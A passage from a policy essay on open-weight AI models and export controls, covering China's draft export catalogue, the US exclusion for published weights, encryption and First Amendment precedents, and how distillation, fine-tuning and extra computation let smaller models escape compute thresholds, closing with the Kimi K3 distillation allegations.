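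The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, offers a less comfortable interpretation, that Beijing is not stopping the outflow of models now but is making clear that it can. Earlier discussions give this some support. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft is much milder because it does not restrict hosted access.

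*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the American think tank FDD, presents the July discussions as mirroring Washington's action against Anthropic and reflecting growing worry about cyberattacks. The worry is plausible, and the two entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities are consistent with it. But officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The Anthropic order came only on 12 June, so officials may well have started before it, with the Manus sale in mind.

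The two readings are compatible. The draft protects open release as it stands, but for new models that protection depends on officials being willing to issue licences automatically. Once the catalogue is in force, they could end open release of the strongest models by reviewing those applications like any others, without new thresholds or a new procedure. Even Yuyuan Tantian, which argues that the draft is good for openness, says the system will let regulators identify and cut off transfers that endanger national security. Regulators have a good commercial reason not to use this power widely, since low prices and improving models have won Chinese developers many users abroad.

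This power matters more to the circumvention argument than anything in the current exemptions. Beijing could use it to stop Moonshot from publishing K3's successor, which Washington cannot do. Beijing could not recall the weights of K3 itself. Unless it also changed the thresholds, Chinese developers could keep publishing small models that rank outside the top ten and contain no sensitive data.

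## Why published weights fall outside United States controls

Unlike China under its draft rules, the United States cannot currently use export controls to stop a developer from publishing a model, because US regulations do not apply to publicly available technology and software. This exclusion for published material is the legal basis for the first premise of the circumvention argument.

Once a model's weights are public, exporters can skip the usual checks on the item, destination, customer and intended use, regardless of the model's training compute or abilities. An American can even send a copy to a company on the Entity List, although Treasury sanctions may still forbid dealing with that company.

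### What counts as publication

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include public libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that any individual can buy, and posting on internet sites open to the public. Weights that anyone can download from a site such as Hugging Face fit the last example.

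Uploading the weights also seems to be uncontrolled, even though it sends them to readers abroad. Older official guidance, the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, told a scientist who planned to publish in a foreign journal that the rules do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". On that reading, Anthropic could have freed Mythos 5 from the Commerce Department's June order by posting its weights, though no company is likely to test this. For the government, that would have been much worse than the outcome it was trying to prevent.

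Licence terms can affect whether a model's weights count as published. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Cooley, explains that open-weight models often come with contract terms on commercial use, redistribution and attribution. People can still pass copies on if a licence only requires them to credit the developer or bans certain uses. A licence that forbids redistribution is harder to reconcile with the definition of "published", and so is a download form that the developer uses to turn people away. A model with such restrictions may be "open" in the ordinary sense and still be subject to the export regulations.

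### BIS's reasons in 2025

The January 2025 framework exempted published weights from entry 4E091, its control on advanced models. They would have been outside the regulations anyway, but the Bureau of Industry and Security still explained why it wanted them there:

- No open-weight model was known to have used more than 10^26 training operations.
- The best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, because their developers had less computing power and lacked some of the closed developers' unpublished methods.
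- Open weights helped people whom a closed developer might never serve. BIS mentioned small groups researching safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies that had built many of the best translation programs for foreign languages.
- Governments and independent researchers could examine open models for dangers.

BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep watching. It based the exemption on judgements about the models of early 2025 and gave no constitutional reason for it, so it could withdraw the exemption if the facts changed. Some of those judgements have held up better than others. Closed models still lead, and Kimi K3 probably took less than 10^26 operations to train. But an open model can sometimes take over a simulated company network, which makes the risks look less remote.

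### Derived, shared, stolen and re-exported weights

If a bank in New York fine-tunes a published model on its own records and keeps the result private, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the new weights because nobody else can download them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes the same approach to encryption. According to its *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, a product does not become publicly available merely because it incorporates open-source code. Its maker has created a new item, which BIS assesses as a whole. The removal of 4E091 left no general control on advanced weights, so the bank could normally send its model to its London office without a licence. But BIS could still impose a licence requirement by letter, which it could not do for the published original.

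If a bank in Paris did the same work, the American rules would probably not apply, because they cover foreign technology that incorporates controlled American technology, and the published model is not controlled.

Sharing weights with a chosen group is not publication. In February 2023, for example, Meta invited researchers to apply for the weights of its LLaMA model and decided case by case who could have them. The rules make an exception for material that its author intends to publish, which covers submissions to reviewers, organisers of open conferences and researchers doing fundamental research. A laboratory could try to use this exception if it sent weights to a university in Zurich for checks before a planned release, but not if it sent them to five favoured customers.

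About a week after Meta released LLaMA, somebody posted its weights online for anyone to download. Read literally, export law's definition of "published" covers the leak, because it does not require the owner's consent. The government could reply that Meta had never lifted its restrictions on sharing the weights. It would also be odd if a thief could end an export control by violating it on a large enough scale. In practice, the legal status of the weights would matter mostly to law-abiding companies, since the weights would keep spreading either way.

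The last case is a foreign open model that passes through the United States, as when someone in Chicago downloads Kimi K3 and sends a copy to a colleague in Brazil. Everything in the United States is in principle subject to the regulations, wherever it came from, but the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes published information and software from that rule too, so the person in Chicago can send K3 freely. If they first fine-tune it and keep the new weights private, they are in the same position as the bank in New York.

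### How encryption code became free to publish

The government has controlled published software before. Until 1996 the State Department licensed the export of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, as a munition. When the Commerce Department took over most of this licensing, it made an exception to the exclusion for published software. Its regulation at the time kept encryption software under control "even when publicly available", according to the text reproduced in *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from COGR, an association of research universities. Posting a program on a website counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

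The rule let people freely export a printed book of encryption source code but restricted the export of the same code on a disk, a gap that still appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001). So supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its source code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned the pages back into computers.

Two academics challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle along with its source code. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him 2–1. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that requiring a license to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no review by a court. The panel did not decide whether the machine-readable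 version of a program was also speech. A few months later the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is no longer binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes computers do things, the court applied "intermediate scrutiny", which lets the government restrict expression if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more than necessary. The government must also show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rule on encryption met this test.

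By then the government had changed the rule. In January 2000 it let people post encryption source code without a licence as long as they told the government where to find it. That October, another rule (Federal Register, 2000) let developers send test versions of encryption software abroad without a licence if they supplied certain information by the time of export. Today BIS treats published encryption source code as outside the regulations once its author has sent the required email.

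The LessWrong essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* rightly cites "longstanding First Amendment protections for code as speech" as a real barrier to restricting weights, but the encryption cases are weaker support for this than people often assume. One opinion was withdrawn, the other left the main question open, and the government backed down before a higher court could settle it. The government was also under heavy pressure from software companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors. The cases still show that a licensing system with vague standards and no deadlines is vulnerable in court.

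### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from the code in those cases because programmers write source code partly for each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. If a 30-billion-parameter model were printed as PGP's source code was, at 5,000 numbers to a page, it would fill six million pages, and a reader would learn nothing from any of them. If weights express nothing, the government needs only a rational reason to restrict them.

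Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that even expressive code can be regulated for what it does. Courts have upheld such restrictions on source code. In 2001, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, although it accepted that the program was speech.

Others start from the text and images that models produce. Another Lawfare essay calls language models "models of expressive activity" and argues that they have a claim to be pure speech. Restrictions would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and use the narrowest means available. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on people's rights instead, arguing that Americans have a right to receive information from any source and that developers exercise editorial judgement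 when they choose training data and decide how a model should behave.

These arguments seem stronger for a model's answers than for its weights. An American who cannot download a model may still be able to use it over the internet and receive the same information. The editorial argument applies better to weights, since they reflect all the developer's choices, but a car also reflects its designers' choices, and that does not make it speech. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can check a scientific claim has a better case, because that is close to what Bernstein did with his code.

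Salib takes a middle position in the *Washington University Law Review*. He argues that a model's output is not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through it, but that rules on AI can still burden people's speech indirectly, as rules on loudspeakers do. Such rules get less demanding review. No court has ruled on weights, but the most probable result seems to be something like this lighter review or the intermediate scrutiny used in *Junger*.

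Under intermediate scrutiny, a developer could use the circumvention argument in court. Suppose BIS stopped an American developer from publishing a model on the grounds that it could carry out cyberattacks. The developer would point to a Chinese model that was already available for download and had the same ability, and ask how the ban reduced the danger. BIS would need evidence that the American model was meaningfully more dangerous, or that a delay would give defenders useful time.

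### Licensing with speech protections built in

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech.

The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly and, to stop a film, to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. The court also had to rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission to people they dislike. For weights, these rules might mean a published capability threshold, a deadline of perhaps 60 days for testing, and permission to publish if the government neither finished in time nor persuaded a judge.

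The June order to Anthropic, which came without a published standard, a deadline or a judge's approval, would have failed almost all of these requirements. A licensing system that met them would be slower to use and harder to abuse, and it would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech. If a court decided that weights are not speech, the government would have lost little except some freedom to delay.

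Testing a model may take longer than a constitutional deadline allows. Film censors could watch a film in an afternoon, but evaluators may need weeks to find out what a model can do without its safeguards. Publication is also irreversible, which gives the government a better argument for caution than the censors had.

### What BIS or Congress could change

The published exclusion is a regulation, so BIS can amend it. It already has an exception for encryption and another, which BIS added in 2020, for computer files for making guns. Files that are ready for a 3D printer or similar machine to use remain subject to the regulations even when somebody posts them online. That condition separates files that direct a machine from descriptions for people to read, and BIS could use similar wording for weights. A new paragraph could keep the weights of models above a given capability threshold under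 control after publication.

BIS could do this without public consultation. The Export Control Reform Act also closes the usual statutory route for challenging an agency in court, which is one reason constitutional claims matter so much. Cremean argues that judges generally defer to the government on exports. But when BIS controls a technology as "emerging", the Act requires officials to consider whether foreigners are developing it too, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would work. Strong Chinese open models make a control harder for BIS to justify on all three counts.

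Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more pessimistic than Cremean about the government's chances, and thinks recent rulings have left it only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Their views may apply to different parts of the problem. Judges may well defer to officials about the danger of a transfer to China, but they have less reason to defer when a rule also stops Americans from sharing something with each other, as any effective ban on posting weights would.

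Congress could give BIS clearer authority. The ENFORCE Act, which Representative Michael McCaul introduced in May 2024, would have let the Commerce Department require licences for AI systems that posed serious security risks, and for Americans' work on them with foreigners. It provisionally defined these systems by what they could do, such as helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction or automating cyberattacks. A House committee approved the bill, but it expired at the end of that Congress. *Curbing Code*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, predicted that officials would base their own restrictions on computing power instead. They did so in January 2025 without the bill, but their restrictions did not cover open weights.

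In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions. Its wording seemed broad enough to cover an American who downloaded a Chinese model, but the bill does not appear to have reached a vote. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would cover only remote use, not downloads.

BIS could also copy the lighter system that replaced encryption licences and require developers above a threshold to notify it before they publish. Notification would interfere much less with speech than a ban. It would give officials time to test a model and warn the companies most exposed to it, but no power to stop its release. China's registration requirement already works roughly like this.

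### Copies and developers beyond reach

No amendment would recall weights that people have already downloaded. The government could order Hugging Face and American cloud companies to remove a model, and most businesses would then stop using it. But somebody planning a cyberattack would keep their copy or get one from a foreign site. An article on Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous for this reason, and that it would be better for each model's risks to determine how its developer releases it.

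American export law also has little control over developers abroad. When an American downloads K3 from a Chinese company, the model is entering the United States, so blocking it would require an import ban or a similar measure. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Their published models would still be available. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, officials also suggested restricting Chinese open models directly, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones, and technology companies campaigned against the idea.

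Washington has more influence before a foreign model exists. The January rule on H200 sales restricts what happens to weights that customers train on rented chips, and BIS could attach similar conditions to other chips. Such conditions would not affect a model trained on Chinese hardware or smuggled chips.

Open development is also spreading beyond the United States and China. Two days after the order to Anthropic, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, according to Lawfare. Neither the American nor the Chinese government could easily have prevented this, because Qwen's weights were already public.

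The first premise is therefore true of every copy already in circulation, and will remain true whatever Congress does. It is also true of future Chinese models under American law, but Beijing could change that. For future American models, it depends on a regulation that BIS could amend within weeks. The courts would then have to decide how much protection weights deserve.

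## How ability passes into models below the threshold

Even if published weights stay outside the law, the thresholds could still work as long as dangerous abilities appear only in models above them. The second premise of the circumvention argument, however, is that developers can reproduce an ability found above a threshold in a model below it. They can use better methods, train a small model for longer, imitate a stronger model, build on a published one, or use more computation for each answer. These techniques matter mainly for thresholds on chips, training compute and size, because a capability threshold applies to any model that has the ability.

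### Cheaper training for everyone

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a simple model of how ability spreads. A developer's spending buys computing operations, and those operations produce a model with a certain level of performance. Cheaper chips increase the number of operations the same spending buys, and better methods increase the performance that the same number of operations produces.

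Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. Either improvement also lets developers, including those who spend the most, get a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for any ability to a quarter of the previous year's number. Three developers have fixed budgets of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations, and some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations at the start. The last three columns show how many operations it would have taken at the start to get the same result as each budget.

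| Year | Operations the ability takes | Large developer | Middle developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^26 |

The middle developer can train a model with the ability after about 20 months and the small one after about 40, both without using 10^26 operations. By then the large developer is far beyond the original ability, and its budget is still a hundred times the small developer's. A government that cares about its lead can accept this, but one that fears the ability itself has 20 months before a second developer gets it.

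Pilz and colleagues add several complications. Leaders tend to raise their spending and keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. A ceiling on useful performance narrows it, because followers keep improving after leaders reach the ceiling. Leaders can also use their head start for defence, such as finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, though a better model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one helped make. If a leader publishes its weights, the small developer can use that model without waiting 40 months.

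### How fast methods improve

The 20-month figure depends on the assumed fourfold gain, and researchers disagree widely about the true number. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed a fourfold gain a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates fourfold to eightfold from Meta's Llama models, depending on the model family and the method, with some margins of error ranging from no gain to tenfold.

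Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year when all training is counted, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares models' training compute with their scores on a combined index of tests. It finds a median gain across ability levels of sixteenfold a year and a weighted average of about sixtyfold. Its author expects roughly twentyfold over the next year.

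Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The Rosetta Stone paper leaves out distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training run. The MIRI essay includes copying from stronger models because it measures "catch-up" progress, or how quickly it gets cheaper to repeat what someone has already done. Catch-up progress is more relevant to export controls, since a follower benefits from savings whether they come from its own ideas or someone else's.

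A 30-billion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens uses 55 times less compute than the old American threshold of 10^26. If methods improve threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations comes within that model's budget after about three years and eight months. At tenfold it takes 21 months, and at sixtyfold just under a year. (This assumes that so small a model can hold the ability at all.)

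None of these estimates deserves much confidence. Epoch AI notes that published figures and their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because researchers have few models to compare and often don't know how much compute went into them. Ho also reports a criticism of his own earlier paper, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. He still thinks the gain is probably several-fold a year, partly because of a comparison between two OpenAI models that took about the same amount of compute to train. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, does far better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho calculates that this is a gain of two- to fivefold a year. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress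 Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter thinks the test scores inflate the result, since developers tune their models for popular tests and some test questions leak into training data. The same commenter considers threefold too low, because estimates from the first stage of training ignore distillation and everything else developers do later. Most of the evidence also predates 2026.

Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so a tenfold annual gain would imply a millionfold improvement between them. Ho doubts that changes in design can explain that much. Developers have also moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the skills they want. Ho counts distillation as part of this shift and gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled copy of the language model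 BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

If efficiency gains came mainly to the largest training runs, limits on chips would both restrict followers' compute and make each operation less productive. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some evidence that the gains do follow this pattern. Its experiments compare the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. Epoch AI reads the results as a 6.3-fold saving in compute at 10^15 operations and a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10^16. A straight-line extrapolation to 10^23 operations would put the saving above 20,000-fold.

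At around 10^16 operations, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware over the same period. Most of the gain at large scale comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the apparently steady flow of new algorithms was partly one good algorithm helping more as compute grew, and that the improvement would have been much smaller without that growth.

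This finding is less reassuring about small models than it seems, because a small model can come from a large training run. Training the 30-billion-parameter model above takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, well into the range where the large savings are supposed to appear. If the finding is right, a university department with a few chips would be held back, but Alibaba would not.

The evidence is also thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. They also left out gains from better data and later training. The Rosetta Stone paper had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale and assumed that they do not. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

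### Training a small model for longer

With a given number of operations, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a model's average error in predicting the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. A common rule of thumb from the same work is that training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 600 billion tokens for a 30-billion-parameter model.

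Developers deliberately go far beyond that point because they pay for training once, but they or their users pay for the model's size every time it answers. By the formula, the 30-billion-parameter model has an error of 2.01 after 600 billion tokens, 1.90 after ten trillion and 1.85 after a hundred trillion. With unlimited text its error would approach 1.80, which a well-balanced run of 10^26 operations reaches with about 330 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. The small model can therefore get close to the large one, but no realistic quantity of text would bring it level.

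Methods and data have improved since 2022, so only the shape of the curve is still a good guide. That shape shows why longer training undermines thresholds and what limits this effect. The ten-trillion-token run stays below the American, European and Chinese compute thresholds, and the model is far below China's size threshold and fits on hardware that no export controls cover. Beyond that run, each tenfold increase in text improves the model less than the last, and the supply of good text is limited.

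### Distillation

Distillation goes further because the small model learns from a stronger model's outputs, not just from ordinary text. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the small model the student.

Suppose a sentence begins "The patient has a fever and a". The teacher gives "cough" a probability of 60 per cent, "rash" 30 per cent and "headache" 10 per cent. The student's probabilities are 50, 20 and 30 per cent. If the developer has only the teacher's text, the student sees one word, say "cough", and training reduces

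loss = −ln q("cough") = −ln 0.5 = 0.69

where q is the student's probability. If the developer has the teacher's probabilities p, training can use all of them at once:

loss = −Σ p(w) ln q(w) = −(0.6 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.3) = 1.02

The second loss is lowest, at 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher wrote the sentence thousands of times, the loss from text would also average 1.02, so the student can eventually learn the same thing from text. It needs many more examples, because each one shows only which word the teacher chose, not how likely the alternatives were.

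This difference favours open-weight teachers. Customers of a closed model normally receive text, perhaps with a few probabilities, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can calculate all the probabilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that training on text alone is only loosely "distillation", but people in the public dispute use the word for training on either text or probabilities.

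DeepSeek tested how much ability survives by distilling its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI reports the results on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
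| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs about a twentieth of the memory. It keeps most of R1's ability. The smallest student still solves most of the easier mathematics problems, but on GPQA it scores not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

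Epoch AI says about four billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, or about 540 hours on a single H100, which would cost around $1,100 at two dollars an hour. These figures exclude Alibaba's original training of the student, Qwen2.5, which DeepSeek got for free because the model was open. A run this small would fall below any compute threshold that a government could plausibly enforce. Entry 4E091's provision on distillation would not have covered it either, because the teacher, R1, was also open.

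Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold for a broad range of abilities and by much more for a narrow one. It bases this on cases such as OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models are often worse at recalling facts, because a smaller model can store fewer of them. Ho would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could do everything its teacher can.

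That distinction makes it harder for controls to prevent misuse. Someone who wants help with one kind of cyberattack doesn't need a model that is also good at history, poetry and Portuguese. A state that wants to rival the best American model does need broad ability, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Developers who are behind also have to run their own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and leading developers can withhold their best models from them entirely.

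Students can sometimes outperform their teachers. In kickstarting, a related technique for programs that learn by trial and error, a student that learned from several specialist teachers matched a program trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, then beat that program's final performance by 42 per cent.

American laboratories say that Chinese competitors distil their models on a large scale. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens. If so, MiniMax had about 25 times as much text as it takes to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by Epoch AI, thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusations, and the volume of text shows an opportunity to learn from Claude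 but not how much the resulting model improved.

### Building on a published model

A developer who downloads an open model benefits from all the compute used to train it and can then train it further. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, estimates that ordinary fine-tuning takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has, though there are exceptions, such as a method that sharply improved results on some tasks using between 0.1 and 1 per cent of that compute.

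To decide when fine-tuning amounts to retraining, Pistillo and Villalobos ask how much extra compute produces an improvement that a tester could distinguish from chance. They put that improvement at a 2 per cent reduction in error. If error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, the extra compute needed is 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1, or about 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15. For DeepSeek-V3, 15 per cent would be about 5 × 10^23 operations, or $700,000 of time on H100s, which a serious company could afford but a hobbyist could not.

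Model expansion is a more ambitious version, in which the developer copies a trained model into part of a larger one, adds new parameters and trains the whole. In one experiment the enlarged model used about half the compute of an ordinary one to match it, and published compute savings range from 20 to 76 per cent. Expansion can keep a model under a compute threshold, but it makes a size threshold like China's harder to stay under because the model gets bigger.

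Building on a published model works only in fields the model already covers, because teaching it a new field takes data and compute on the scale of ordinary training. Removing safeguards or adapting a strong general model to one task takes little of either.

### More computation for each answer

A developer can also get better answers without changing the model, by having it generate longer reasoning or many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on an answer can improve performance as much as about 100 times the training computation would. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. Beyond that, the benefit usually levels off, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times the computation on an answer can match the effect of 1,000 to 10,000 times the training computation.

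Repeated attempts help models in mathematics and programming partly because correct answers are easy to recognise. If one of a thousand programs passes its tests, the 999 failures don't matter. The same is true of many cyberattacks, since an attacker can see whether an exploit works. A person trying to make a pathogen usually can't check a thousand suggestions, so repeated attempts help much less.

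A compute threshold does not count this extra computation, but chip controls do affect it. A 30-billion-parameter model uses 6 × 10^13 operations to produce an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens. If an answer takes a thousand times as many operations, one H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak needs two and a half minutes to produce it, a delay that a patient attacker can easily accept. A company answering a million such questions a day would need about 1,750 H100s, compared with two for ordinary answers.

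Developers now build this trade-off into their products. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later training of a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. The same page summarises a study that found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to be as large an advance as the transformer on some tests.

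### Repairing compute thresholds

Fine-tuning, model reuse (which includes distillation), expansion and extra computation at the time of answering are the four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos find in compute thresholds. They propose a repair for each:

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable improvement from about 15% extra compute | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
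| Model reuse | Up to 10 times less compute | Cover the student if the teacher is covered, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expansion | 20–76% less compute | Lower a threshold of 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25 |
| Extra computation per answer | About 100 times less training | Convert it into training compute and add it |

A particular concern is that a developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never sell it, and market only a distilled student. Under export controls, this would be an easy way to keep the large model at home while sending its abilities abroad. Entry 4E091 would probably have covered this case, but the European law only partly does. It counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training text, but has no provision for the compute used to train the teacher.

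The fix for extra computation looks the least workable, because users decide how long to run a published model and the developer may never know. Enforcing any of the other fixes requires knowing how the developer trained its model. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the United States, the European Union and Britain had no independent technical way to check developers' compute figures or tell whether somebody had used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

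The list also leaves out better algorithms, better data and longer training of small models, because these are ordinary engineering rather than loopholes that better drafting could close.

### The Kimi K3 allegations

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 15 July 2026. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the company of developing it by covertly distilling American models on a large scale, targeting Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". Kratsios also said that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The GB300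 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to Chinese firms.

Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. China rejected the claims and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the answer was to embrace Chinese AI, not ban it.

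A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post and several outside experts, who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

Xian's argument rules out the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from them. Anthropic had first released Fable on 9 June and sold it for three days, so the whole period was 36 days with a long gap in the middle. Distillation can also happen at the very end of training. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3, a thousand H100s could train it on four billion tokens in under three hours and on 100 billion in under three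 days. Collecting the text would probably take longer than training on it. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had already alleged.

The best independent evidence on K3 is about its performance. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI research, lists it second on one general index of tests, third on another and first in a ranking of web-page programming. It concludes that distillation from closed American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", and credits Moonshot with applying established methods well in data, algorithms, architecture and tools. Only Moonshot knows what it trained on, so this is an informed judgement from outside, but it fits Epoch AI's view that imitation alone does not get a developer to the frontier.

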